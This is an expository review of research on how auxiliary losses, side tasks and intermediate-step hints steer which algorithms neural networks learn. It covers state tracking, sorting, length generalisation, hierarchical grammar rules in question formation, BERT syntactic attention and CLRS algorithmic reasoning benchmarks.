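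The researchers first tried adding a task before the main training. They generated documents of 100 symbols, using the six three-object moves as symbols but requiring no tracking. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain symbols. Networks that started from random weights and learned to predict the next symbol in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm, and a different set of topics had the same effect. Training on documents of random symbols did not change the share of networks that learned each algorithm, so practice at next-symbol prediction was not enough. It is unclear why topics lead networks to the associative algorithm. The order of symbols within a topic-based document carries no information, so one might have expected the task to encourage counting, and therefore the parity-based algorithm.

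Training on parity first had the opposite effect. The network learned to output 1 for odd and 0 for even, then trained on the full order. GPT-2 and Pythia networks that started from random weights then learned the parity-based algorithm. The Pythia result is weak evidence, because those networks already tended to learn that algorithm. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Pythia networks already trained on text, which normally learn the associative algorithm. These networks consistently learned the parity-based algorithm instead.

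In these experiments, training on the side task ended before the main training began, so the two gradients did not act on the weights together as they do when a side loss is added to the main loss. The results show that a side task can influence which algorithm a network learns, and that the main training does not undo this influence for at least 10,000 steps, when the researchers classified the networks.

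An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to that case. The researchers attached a linear classifier to an early layer, such as layer 3, and added a loss for predicting the parity from that layer's activations. In a second version, the classifier predicted both the parity and the current move. Networks trained with either version consistently learned the parity-based algorithm. The second version usually did better on long sequences, perhaps because a loss on parity alone doesn't train the early layer to keep the details of each move, which later layers need to find the rest of the answer.

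This is among the most direct evidence that an auxiliary loss can determine which algorithm a network learns. The accuracy curves are better evidence than a parity probe at layer 3 would be, because they come from the main output. If the network computed parity only for the extra classifier, we would not expect its main answers to keep the right parity after their order became wrong.

But the brief appendix omits the number of runs and the weight of the extra loss, and it reports no control with a meaningless target. The researchers also did not remove the loss partway through, although the parity pretraining results suggest that the algorithm would have survived its removal.

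The parity target steered networks towards the algorithm that usually does worse on long sequences, even though the target was correct and relevant to the answer. An accurate intermediate target can therefore be a bad choice, because it may lead the network to compute an easy part of the answer separately and leave a remainder that is harder to compute reliably.

Changing the length of the training sequences had no clear effect on which algorithm the networks learned. The researchers expected short sequences to favour the associative algorithm, since counting saves less work on them, so they trained five GPT-2 networks on the first 10 moves, then 25, 50 and 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-based one. All five were perfect on 25 moves, but only the associative networks could then handle 50 moves without further training.

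### When parity is all that a network learns

Zhang and Li repeated the three-object training with Pythia-160M. They trained four networks, three from random weights and one already trained on text. One learned parity first and three learned the associative algorithm. In a separate set of eight runs from random weights, seven learned parity first, so a handful of runs is a poor guide to how often networks learn each algorithm. With five objects and smaller networks, they trained 36 pairs of seeds at each of three depths, and none learned the associative algorithm. Between 28 and 33 runs at each depth learned parity first, and the rest made no progress.

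A network that learns parity first may never learn the full order. Smaller four-layer Transformers trained on three objects got parity right about 99.9% of the time between positions 17 and 100, but got the full order right only a third of the time. They had narrowed the answer to the three orders with the right parity, but chose among those no better than chance. One network trained on four objects for five million updates tracked the order reliably for only nine moves. Beyond position 17, it still got parity right 99.7% of the time, but chose among the 12 orders with that parity no better than chance.

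A possible reason is that examples with the same parity but different orders push the weights in different directions. In nine networks trained on this and similar tasks, Zhang and Li measured the part of the gradient that should train the network to distinguish such orders. At position 40, the contributions from different examples nearly cancelled, and their sum was 0.8 to 3.3% of what it would have been if they had all pointed the same way. Several changes to the gradients failed to lengthen the stretch that the network tracked correctly, so it is still unclear whether the cancellation causes this limit.

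This complicates the classification in Li and colleagues' steering experiments. A rule that compares the two cutoffs would classify a network as parity-based if it tracked the parity for 100 moves and the full order for only nine, even though it had learned the parity step but not the whole algorithm. The patching results show that some of the ordinary networks also combined blocks. Running the same tests on the networks trained with the extra parity loss would show how many of them did.

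### Sorting with a successor task

In the state-tracking experiments, the side task led networks to learn a different algorithm. In a sorting task studied by Awasthi and Gupta (2023) in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, the side task greatly improved results on long inputs, but the algorithm seems to have stayed the same. They trained two-layer Transformers from scratch to sort lists of up to 20 numbers between 1 and 100, and tested them on lists of 100 numbers.

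After ordinary training, the network sorted fewer than 1% of the long lists correctly. Neither 160 times as much data nor six times as many layers changed that, though both helped on lists of 50. The researchers then alternated the sorting updates with updates on a successor task. Given the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the number 4, the network had to output 5, the next number in sorted order. With 160 million training examples, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4%. It reached 92.6% when a tenth of the training lists contained many repeated numbers. A network trained on those same lists without the successor task stayed close to zero. None of the training lists, for either task, had more than 20 numbers.

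Other side tasks that seem just as relevant helped little or not at all. One was to identify which of two repeated numbers occurred less often, information a sorting network might need to output the right number of copies. Accuracy on long lists was lower with this task than with no side task. Another, completing a run of repeated numbers, helped only slightly.

To see how the networks sorted, the researchers compared their activations with the vectors that represent each number at the input and output. In a network trained without a side task, the activation at the end-of-list marker already pointed toward the smallest number after the first attention layer. At each number in the output, the second attention layer pointed toward both that number and the next one up, and the final layer removed the current number. The network sorted by finding the minimum and then repeatedly finding the successor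 of the current number.

Networks trained with the successor task showed the same two operations but carried them out more accurately, especially on lists longer than any in training. The added task therefore seems to have strengthened an algorithm that the network would have learned anyway. The researchers measured what the activations contained but did not patch or ablate them. However, a second experiment also suggests that the problem was how accurately the network carried out the operations.

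An attention head picks out one item by giving it a higher score than the rest. If the score is higher by g, the item's share of the attention is

eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1)

where n is the number of items. With g = 5, the share is about 89% for 20 items and 60% for 100. The same head thus becomes less decisive as the list gets longer. Awasthi and Gupta corrected for this by multiplying the scores by β ln n, with β learned in training. In the example, a head with 89% at 20 items would then have about 96% at 100. Without any side task, this raised accuracy on lists of 100 from zero to 45.2%. With the successor task, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.8%. Much of the benefit of the side task was therefore available from a change that taught the network nothing new about sorting.

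Intermediate targets helped much less with adding 1 to a number. The networks were trained on numbers of up to ten digits, and the side task was to also output the carries. The side task raised accuracy on 15-digit numbers from 41% to 47.7%, while the attention correction alone reached 62.1%. On 20-digit numbers, the network with the side task was right only 0.5% of the time. A later paper, *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi et al., 2025), reports large gains on longer sequences in sorting and reversal from a method that identifies suitable side tasks before training on them.

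### Borrowing length from another task

A side task can also use longer inputs than the main task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer Transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. One related task was addition without carrying, where 47 + 86 gives 23. Another was marking the columns that produce a carry, which both columns do in this example. The two outputs together determine the actual sum, 133.

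Networks trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. With the longer side tasks, the best networks could add numbers about as long as those in the side tasks, but they still failed beyond 32 digits. Subtraction also worked as a side task, and results were similar for copying and changing strings of text and for finding paths through mazes. Longer inputs alone were not enough. Addition did not improve when the side task was to copy the first of two long numbers, and practice at reversing long strings did not help networks copy them.

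The effect varied noticeably across five runs with the same data and different starting weights. Within a single run, accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training, while accuracy on numbers of up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed high. The side task therefore changed what the network computed on long inputs, but this change was not visible in its accuracy on shorter ones. The side task may have replaced the algorithm for addition, or it may have made the same algorithm work at positions where it had not worked before.

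To look for parts of the network that both tasks used, Cai and colleagues ablated each of the 36 attention heads at many points in training and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. When addition did well on long inputs, it tended to depend on the same heads as subtraction, and the two tasks also had more similar attention patterns. For the string tasks, only the overlap in heads followed this trend, and for addition paired with copying, neither measure did.

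This is consistent with addition reusing a circuit learned for the side task, but doesn't establish it. If a network already fails at long additions, removing a head can't make it much worse, so the two tasks may seem to rely on different heads only because the network is failing at one of them. The experiment also compares two tasks within one network, rather than comparing networks trained with and without the side task. A more direct test would be to copy a shared head's activations from a long subtraction into a long addition and check whether the answer changes as expected from the copied information.

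## Does the training objective decide between grammatical structure and word order?

Two possible rules for forming English questions differ much as checking the nesting of brackets differs from counting them. Both rules move an auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence. Given "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?". In "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", both rules move "does", so a network trained only on questions of this kind can learn either rule.

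Earlier studies disagreed about which rule Transformers learn. Several found that they learn the linear rule. Murty and colleagues (2023) reported that they switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they handle familiar sentences correctly, which resembles grokking in arithmetic. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that these studies had also used different training objectives, so they compared five objectives on the same data.

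### Five objectives, one set of sentences

The networks were small Transformers trained from random weights, so none had been trained on ordinary text. For English questions, the training set had 50,000 statements to turn into questions, all fitting both rules, and 50,000 statements to copy. Some of the copied statements had a relative clause after the subject, as in the example of the walrus that doesn't sing, but the training set never included the corresponding questions. The other four tasks were forming German questions, forming passive sentences, changing the past tense to the present, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. In each, both a hierarchical rule and a linear rule fitted all the training examples.

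In language modelling, the network predicts each word of the statement and the question from the words before it. In prefix language modelling, it predicts only the words of the question. In sequence-to-sequence training, it also predicts only the question, but a separate part of the network processes the statement. The other two objectives are to predict the auxiliary that belongs at the front of the question and to fill in blanks where an auxiliary might go.

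Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but only those trained with language modelling did well on unfamiliar ones across all five tasks. They averaged about 100% on German questions and passives, and about 75% on English questions and the change of tense, where only some seeds were perfect. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, also learned the hierarchical rule for English questions when trained with language modelling, but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

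The sequence-to-sequence networks changed the tense of sentences almost as accurately as the language-modelling networks, but they may have used a shortcut. The first noun in those sentences is always the subject, so a network can choose the right verb form by matching the verb to the first noun, without using any grammar. Probes identified each word's grammatical category with 99% accuracy from the final layer of the language-modelling network, compared with 50% from that of the sequence-to-sequence network.

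### What a loss on the input words adds

Two of the five objectives make a direct test of an added loss. If the prefix network reads the statement from left to right, as a language model does, the two differ only in λ:

L = L_output + λL_input

L_input is the loss for predicting the words of the statement, and λ is 1 for language modelling and 0 for prefix language modelling. Predicting the statement is not part of forming the question, so L_input is an auxiliary objective in the sense used here.

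With six layers and λ = 0, none of the five seeds fully learned the hierarchical rule for English questions. Ahuja and colleagues then varied the depth, width and number of attention heads. The best prefix setting, with 12 layers, averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds scored perfectly. Language modelling averaged 76% without this search. On German questions and passives, some of the prefix networks, typically the deeper ones, did as well as language models.

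Networks can therefore learn the hierarchical rule without a loss on the input words, but that loss makes the outcome more common and less dependent on architecture. It is less clear whether the loss changes which rule a network ends up with or only how soon it learns the hierarchical one. The runs on English questions all ended at 300,000 steps, and even the language models learned the hierarchical rule long after they had mastered the familiar sentences. A prefix network that still followed the linear rule when training ended may have settled on it, or may have needed more time to learn the hierarchical rule.

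### The sentences that the extra loss applies to

The effect also depends on the copying task. When Ahuja and colleagues removed it, accuracy on unfamiliar English questions fell sharply, even with language modelling. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the language-modelling objective and the questions fixed and changed only the copied statements, with 50 seeds for each version. No network learned the hierarchical rule without copying, or when every copied statement had its relative clause at the end, as in "the dogs that do wait". When the relative clause always interrupted the main clause, most networks learned it. All the networks scored 100% on familiar questions.

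Together, the two studies suggest that the loss on input words helps because predicting the main verb requires the network to keep track of its subject across a clause. After "My walrus who does like the dogs", a language model should expect "does" or "doesn't", which agree with "walrus", and not "do", which would agree with "dogs". Copying the same sentence requires much less, because the network can repeat the input word by word. If this explanation is right, the loss on input words should help little when no clause separates the subject from its verb. Varying the objective and the copied sentences together would test this, but neither study did so.

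Results were less predictable when networks trained on a mix of the two kinds of statement. When a tenth of the copied statements had no interrupting clause, some runs settled at 0% accuracy on unfamiliar questions, some settled at 100%, and the rest swung between the rules throughout training. Accuracy on familiar questions remained stable. Qin and colleagues argue that mixed training sentences also caused the late switch to the hierarchical rule that Murty and colleagues found, because they made the two rules compete. Networks trained on only one kind of statement learned a rule directly.

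The variety of sentence structures in the 50,000 copied statements also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the general rule. A relevant and correct side task can therefore fail to teach a general rule if its examples are too similar.

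### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues next asked whether a network that follows one rule has also learned the other. They added a gate to each of the 48 attention heads in networks trained with language modelling, so that each head could be shut off. They then froze all the weights and trained only the gates. One set of trained gates made the network succeed on 100 unfamiliar questions, and another made it fail on them while still succeeding on familiar ones.

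At step 15,000, the full network got 30% of the unfamiliar questions right. One subset of its heads got all of them right, while another got all of them wrong but every familiar question right, as the linear rule would. A linear subset first appeared at about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still got only 5% of the unfamiliar questions right. Both were still there at the end of training.

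The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so the gates did not create these rules themselves. The result also depended on the data being ambiguous. After the researchers added 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule fits, they tried 128 settings of the pruning procedure and never found a linear subnetwork.

So an objective might change which of two existing mechanisms controls the answer, rather than which one forms. Pruning networks trained without the loss on input words would help test this. If those networks also contain a hierarchical subnetwork, the added loss changes the balance between the two mechanisms. If they don't, the added loss helps create the hierarchical one.

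Finding a subset of heads that follows a rule doesn't prove that the full network uses those heads in the same way. In networks with one head per layer, the researchers found neither subset, although these networks got about 70% of unfamiliar questions right. Li and colleagues, who trained the bracket networks, also trained 79 language models to form questions and looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the question starts. Networks with such a head mostly followed the hierarchical rule, but ablating those heads barely changed the answers to unfamiliar questions.

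### Why whole sentences might favour grammar

Moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than finding the main clause. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the comparison changes when a network has to predict every word. A description of the whole language may then be shorter if it is built from phrases, because one rule for noun phrases serves both subjects and objects. They tested this on the verb-agreement task by scoring grammars according to Bayes' rule:

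log P(grammar | data) = log P(data | grammar) + log P(grammar) + constant

The first term on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data. The second measures its simplicity and falls as the grammar uses more symbols and rules. The data were sentence types, sequences of categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The researchers wrote one grammar that builds sentences from phrases and makes verbs agree with their subjects, and another that builds them word by word and makes verbs agree with the nearest noun. For comparison, they added a plain list of the training sentences and a grammar that lets any word follow any other.

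| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word by word | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of sentences | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

Higher totals are better. With 120 sentence types, the phrase grammar has a clearly higher total than the word-by-word grammar, which fits slightly better but needs 63 rules instead of 38. With only 12 types, the any-order grammar has the highest total because grammatical structure doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Transformers trained on the two sets showed the same pattern. With 120 types, they selected the verb form that agrees with the subject almost every time. With 12, they did so about half the time, favoring neither grammatical structure nor word order.

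This fits the finding that varied sentences matter, but it is a correlation across two datasets and one task. The calculation does not directly cover the other four objectives. It would be more convincing if it predicted which rule a network learns as λ rises from 0 to 1.

### Rewarding and penalising grammatical attention

An added loss can also act on a network's attention. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, which learns to fill in masked words in ordinary text. At around 20,000 steps of normal training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards, which suggests that the attention pattern helps BERT with grammar. But across 25 copies of BERT trained from different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with grammar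 scores.

The researchers therefore changed the pattern during training. They used parsing software to find the linked words and added a term to the loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over every word i and every word j that depends on it grammatically, and

γ(i, j) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j and each maximum is over all heads and layers. A positive λ penalises grammatical attention and a negative λ rewards it. The grammar tests consist of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and BERT should find the first more probable. Guessing would give 50%. The results are averages over three seeds.

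| Grammatical attention | Main loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Main loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

If the penalty only slowed BERT's learning, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one from earlier in training. In the table, the penalised networks had a main loss of 1.76 after 300,000 steps, almost the same as the ordinary networks after 100,000. The penalised and ordinary networks also did about equally well on other language tasks, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.74. But the penalised networks scored 62% on grammar, compared with 74% for the ordinary ones. Their grammar scores had not risen since step 100,000, although their main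 loss had kept falling. The standard error on the 62% is five points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a delay alone is unlikely to explain it.

Rewarding grammatical attention lowered the main loss early in training but raised it later, and any change in grammar scores was within the noise of ordinary training. BERT seems to need some grammatical attention, but adding more doesn't improve its grammar scores.

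Even so, the penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely associated pattern might cause the effect. A penalty on unlinked pairs of words at the same distances would help separate the two explanations.

### Stopping the penalty early or late

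The penalised networks' loss began to drop sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before ordinary networks developed grammatical attention. For a short time they did better than ordinary networks, so the penalty did not simply slow learning from the start. Chen and colleagues attribute the early improvement to an alternative strategy that uses the general content of a passage more than its local grammar. The penalised networks first improved at predicting masked words from long stretches of text and only later from short ones. Their attention was also concentrated on a few words that were not necessarily nearby. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses, so this account is tentative.

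The researchers then set λ to zero at different points in training. When they did this long before step 6,000, grammatical attention appeared sooner and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. Setting λ to zero at step 3,000 worked best and gave a slightly lower main loss at step 100,000. By step 300,000, that advantage had disappeared.

Longer penalties delayed and weakened the rise in grammatical attention, until there was no sharp rise. The networks did worst on every measure when the penalty stopped during the transition, at about 6,000 steps. They did better when it stopped after the transition, though by then they no longer developed the usual structure. Because networks whose penalty ends later have less time to recover before any fixed checkpoint, the researchers repeated the comparison 50,000 steps after each penalty ended and found the same overall pattern.

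The early penalty thus mainly changed the speed of learning, while the late penalty had an effect that continued after it was removed. This persistence differs from that in the two-weight model, where the weights did not move because the main loss was the same for every split. BERT's main loss was lower with grammatical attention than without it, so restoring the structure would have reduced the loss, yet ordinary training did not restore it. That suggests the alternative strategy led the network's weights to a region from which the better solution was hard to reach.

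It is unclear how permanent this is, and a network might still recover later. The researchers made their main comparisons of release times at 100,000 steps and analysed no run beyond 300,000 because longer runs often became unstable.

The probabilities that networks assigned to the masked words still differed after the networks were released from the brief penalty at step 3,000. They differed from those of ordinary networks by more than the probabilities of two ordinary networks with different seeds differed from each other. The released networks' internal representations, however, became about as similar to those of ordinary networks as the representations of two ordinary networks are to each other. An added loss can therefore have a lasting effect on a network's outputs even after its effect on average performance has gone. Nobody has identified which part of the computation differs.

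### Newer losses based on parse trees

More recent work has mostly tried to promote grammatical structure. In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024) trained a language model's attention weights to reflect parse trees, which show how words group into phrases. Their networks beat ordinary ones on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found no clear benefit when they rewarded grammatical attention, but the two studies used different losses, models and tests.

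Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, applied a loss to the outputs of a few attention heads. If hₖ is the combined output of those heads after word k, scaled to length 1, the score of a phrase from word i to word j is

S(i, j) = sin(angle between hⱼ and hᵢ₋₁) + sin(angle between hⱼ₊₁ and hⱼ)

The score is high when the vector at the end of the phrase is perpendicular to the vectors just before and just after the phrase. In "the old walrus", the parse tree groups "old" with "walrus", so the loss favours splitting the phrase after "the" over splitting it after "old". If s(q) is the sum of the scores of the two parts when the split comes after word q, and the tree puts the split after word p, the loss for the phrase is

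log Σ exp s(q) − s(p)

where the sum runs over all possible splits. The total loss adds this up over every phrase in the tree. The parse trees are needed only during training.

Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer language models on English questions for 500,000 steps, with four seeds. Average accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 42.1% without the added loss and 99.6% with it. The networks with the loss reached their final accuracy after about 43,000 steps, and the ordinary ones after 460,000. Nandi and colleagues describe this as grokking more than ten times faster, but the ordinary networks did not reach the same accuracy, and the best of them got only 66.9%.

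The change of tense separates speed from outcome more clearly. The loss raised final accuracy from 47.2% to 90.4% but reduced the time to reach the final level only from 427,000 steps to 391,000. Some of the accuracy gain might come from the first-noun shortcut that Ahuja and colleagues described. Testing every verb in a sentence could detect that shortcut.

The parse trees, like the depth target in the bracket task, fit both rules, because a network could represent the tree perfectly and still move the first auxiliary. The loss probably works by making the main clause easy to find, which makes the hierarchical rule easier to learn. We can't tell from these accuracy scores whether the network forms its questions with the heads that the loss trained. Patching those heads would test this directly.

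Probes would be a poor substitute because, as with bracket depth, a successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses information its loss trained it to encode. *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations* (2024) describes networks that read a sentence and predict where objects should go in a picture. Information about the parse tree faded in the later layers of ordinary networks, but an added loss that matched objects to positions in the tree preserved it almost perfectly.

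The phrase loss had smaller effects on ordinary text. Nandi and colleagues trained 16-layer language models on a large set of parsed sentences, and adding the loss raised SyntaxGym scores from 71.9% to 80.0%. Networks trained with the loss on half the data beat ordinary networks trained on all of it. The gap between the two kinds of network widened as the data grew, at least up to the amount used in the experiment. If the loss only sped up learning, one would expect the ordinary networks to catch up with more data.

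Grammar scores sometimes improved while predictions on unfamiliar text got worse. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In one experiment, the added loss reduced perplexity on text from another collection from 49.1 to 44.6. In a different experiment, the models learned to predict words from Wikipedia articles, while the phrase loss used a separate set of parsed sentences. The phrase loss raised SyntaxGym scores from 69.4% to 73.7%, but it also raised perplexity on the outside collection from 331.5 to 411.1. When the models also learned to predict words in the parsed sentences, the phrase loss improved both measures, raising SyntaxGym scores from 67.2% to 76.7% and lowering perplexity from 53.2 to 50.8. Nandi and colleagues suspect that without that extra training, the main objective had not trained the internal vectors well enough on that kind of sentence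 for the phrase loss to shape them usefully.

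## When a network is taught an algorithm's steps, does its answer depend on them?

A loss based on parse trees gives a network one structure to represent for each sentence, whereas researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning supervise every step of a known procedure. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's standard test, which covers 30 classical algorithms from a textbook, including ones that sort a list, search a string and find the shortest route through a graph. Networks train on problems with up to 16 elements, such as a list of 16 numbers, and are tested on problems with 64. Each training example contains the input, the answer and hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step.

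### One pass of a sort

Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Starting from 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, it inserts the 2 and then the 4, which gives 2, 4, 5, 3, 1. The next pass inserts the 3 between 2 and 4. The benchmark stores the order of the list as pointers from each number to the one before it, so this pass changes three pointers: 3 now points to 2, 4 points to 3, and 1 points to 5. The hint contains all five pointers, a marker on the number being inserted, and a marker on the number that will follow it.

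The network treats each number as a node in a graph. At each step the nodes exchange messages and update their hidden states, using the same weights every time, and small output layers predict the next hint. If the network gives the correct target of a pointer probability p, that pointer adds −log p to the loss, which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.05 for p = 0.95. The total is

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

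where t runs over the steps. This is the usual sum of a main and an auxiliary loss, with λ = 1.

After the last pass, the pointers in the hint give the sorted order, so a network that followed the steps could copy its answer from them. But a separate output layer produces the answer from the final hidden state. Each step receives the previous step's predicted hints and hidden state, and the hidden state can hold any information. The answer therefore may or may not depend on the hints.

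Veličković and colleagues considered hints, the algorithm's intermediate steps, fundamental to progress. All sorting algorithms give the same answers, so only the steps can show which one a network should learn, and a small set of inputs and answers may not identify any algorithm. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of depth-first and breadth-first search, which explore a graph in different orders but produce identical answers if the graph has no loops. Hints would distinguish them. The hope, which *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) restates, is that a network trained on the steps will keep to the algorithm on larger inputs instead of relying on accidental patterns in the training data.

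The first results on larger inputs were poor. One of the networks that Veličković and colleagues trained with hints scored above 90% on nearly all tasks with 16 elements, but with 64 elements it averaged only 45% across tasks and 12% on sorting.

### Better scores without the steps

Mahdavi and colleagues trained three kinds of network on all 30 algorithms, with and without hints. Removing the hints raised the average score on the larger problems from 51.0% to 60.0% for the first kind, from 52.3% to 57.0% for the second and from 44.7% to 49.5% for the third. The versions without hints did better on 22, 20 and 16 of the 30 algorithms, respectively. One of the networks also used the hints to decide which nodes could exchange messages, so removing them changed more than the loss. But the other two also did better without hints.

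These scores don't measure how the hints changed the computation. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks on insertion sort, gave them lists of 64 numbers, and compared the pointers each network predicted after every step with its final answer. In the network trained without hints, almost all the pointers matched the final answer within the first few steps. The network trained with hints updated its pointers more gradually, in roughly the algorithm's order. But it had not properly learned how its intermediate pointers related to its answer, even though the two should be identical after the last pass. They suggest that a network may treat the hints as a separate task.

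Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found an even weaker connection between the answer and the steps in the benchmark's own network. Over 1,000 training updates, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly moved. They then applied the final output layer to the hidden states after each step, for 64 lists of 16 numbers. This gave a correctly sorted list in 32 cases by step 4 and in 52 by step 10. Insertion sort finished none of the 64 lists before step 14.

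The two studies differ on how well a network learns the hints, perhaps because Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000 updates, but both suggest that the network reaches its answer by a method other than the one in the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that they used the output layer at steps where the network normally doesn't use it, and that an early answer doesn't show which procedure produced it. Neither study intervened on the hints. Because the network receives its predicted pointers back as input, one could replace a few of them halfway through a run and see whether the final order changes to match.

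### Using hints to show what doesn't matter

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, agreed that predicting hints had helped networks follow the steps more than it had improved their answers. They kept the hints but replaced the loss for predicting them with a contrastive loss. For each training example, they constructed a larger input on which the algorithm's next step is the same, and the contrastive loss pushed the network to represent that step in the same way for both inputs. For example, bubble sort begins by comparing the first two numbers, so its first step is the same for 2, 1, 3 as for 2, 1, 5, 3, but different for 2, 5, 1, 3.

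The new method, Hint-ReLIC, raised the score on heapsort, another sorting algorithm, from 32.1% to 95.2%. Extra hints that reverse each pointer raised the score to 49.1% on their own. Hint-ReLIC also beat training without hints on 15 of 17 algorithms.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova replied with a network that scored 98.7% on sorting without any hints, compared with 95.2% for Hint-ReLIC's best sorting result. They still fed the network's intermediate predictions back into it, but let it learn what those should contain. They also removed the positions of the numbers in the list, which the answer doesn't need. Their network also used a contrastive loss, which compared lists whose numbers have the same relative order, such as 2, 9, 5 and 1, 8, 3, and pushed the network to represent matching numbers alike at every step. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers treats such lists identically,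 so this loss doesn't favour one such algorithm over another.

| Score on 64 elements | Hints predicted | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | New design, no hints | New design with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.95% | not tested |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% | not tested |

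The new design scores the same on both sorting tasks because, without hints, the tasks are identical. Its 90.7% score has a standard error of 8.2 points, so much of the reliability came from the contrastive loss. The sorting result is therefore evidence against prescribing the steps, but not against auxiliary objectives in general. On shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, hints still gave a large advantage when used to enforce invariance.

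More recent results are still mixed. In *FloydNet* (2026), hints improved six tasks, including depth-first search, but not most of the others. The networks with hints had 8 layers instead of 32 to 80, because predicting hints takes extra memory.

### Closing the other route

If the hidden state lets a network bypass its steps, one remedy is to restrict what the hidden state can carry. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2024) required the network to assign each node and edge one of a few fixed states after every step, and erased everything else from the hidden state. Numbers such as distances stayed in a separate store, where the network could only compare, move, add or increase them by one. The hints specified what each state should be.

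These networks were trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes and made no errors on any of six tasks, even on graphs with 1,600 nodes. In breadth-first search on graphs of 1,600 nodes, an older network trained with hints got 98.5% of the individual pointers right, but it never got all the pointers in a graph right. Because the new networks had so few states, the researchers could check every possible transition and guarantee correct answers on graphs of any size.

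Both the restriction and the hints were necessary. Without the restriction, the same design did no better than older networks. The researchers tested training without hints only on breadth-first search, and no network reached a perfect score even on validation problems. The best ones used their k states to number the nodes by distance from the start, and failed on nodes more than k steps away. So the restriction forced the answer to go through the states, and the hints determined which algorithm those states carried out.

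Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied this approach to insertion sort. Their network trained on lists of 16 numbers and then sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly. Besides hints for every state and every number, it needed one more auxiliary loss. An extra node collected information from the whole list, and during training a small output layer had to predict from that node whether the current number had reached its place. Without this loss, the network sorted no lists correctly, even with 16 numbers, although the extra node still received all the information it needed. The comparison used runs of 1,000 epochs, so longer training might have closed the gap.

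Even when the answer must depend on the steps, the steps may depend on the wrong things. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) studied breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node. The hint is the set of nodes reached so far, and they read the answer from the step at which the network first marked each node as reached. They trained 23 networks that differed only in their seed and tested them on long chains of tightly connected clusters. Seventeen were perfect, but the other six were correct only at first and then marked distant nodes as reached too early, although they had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs.

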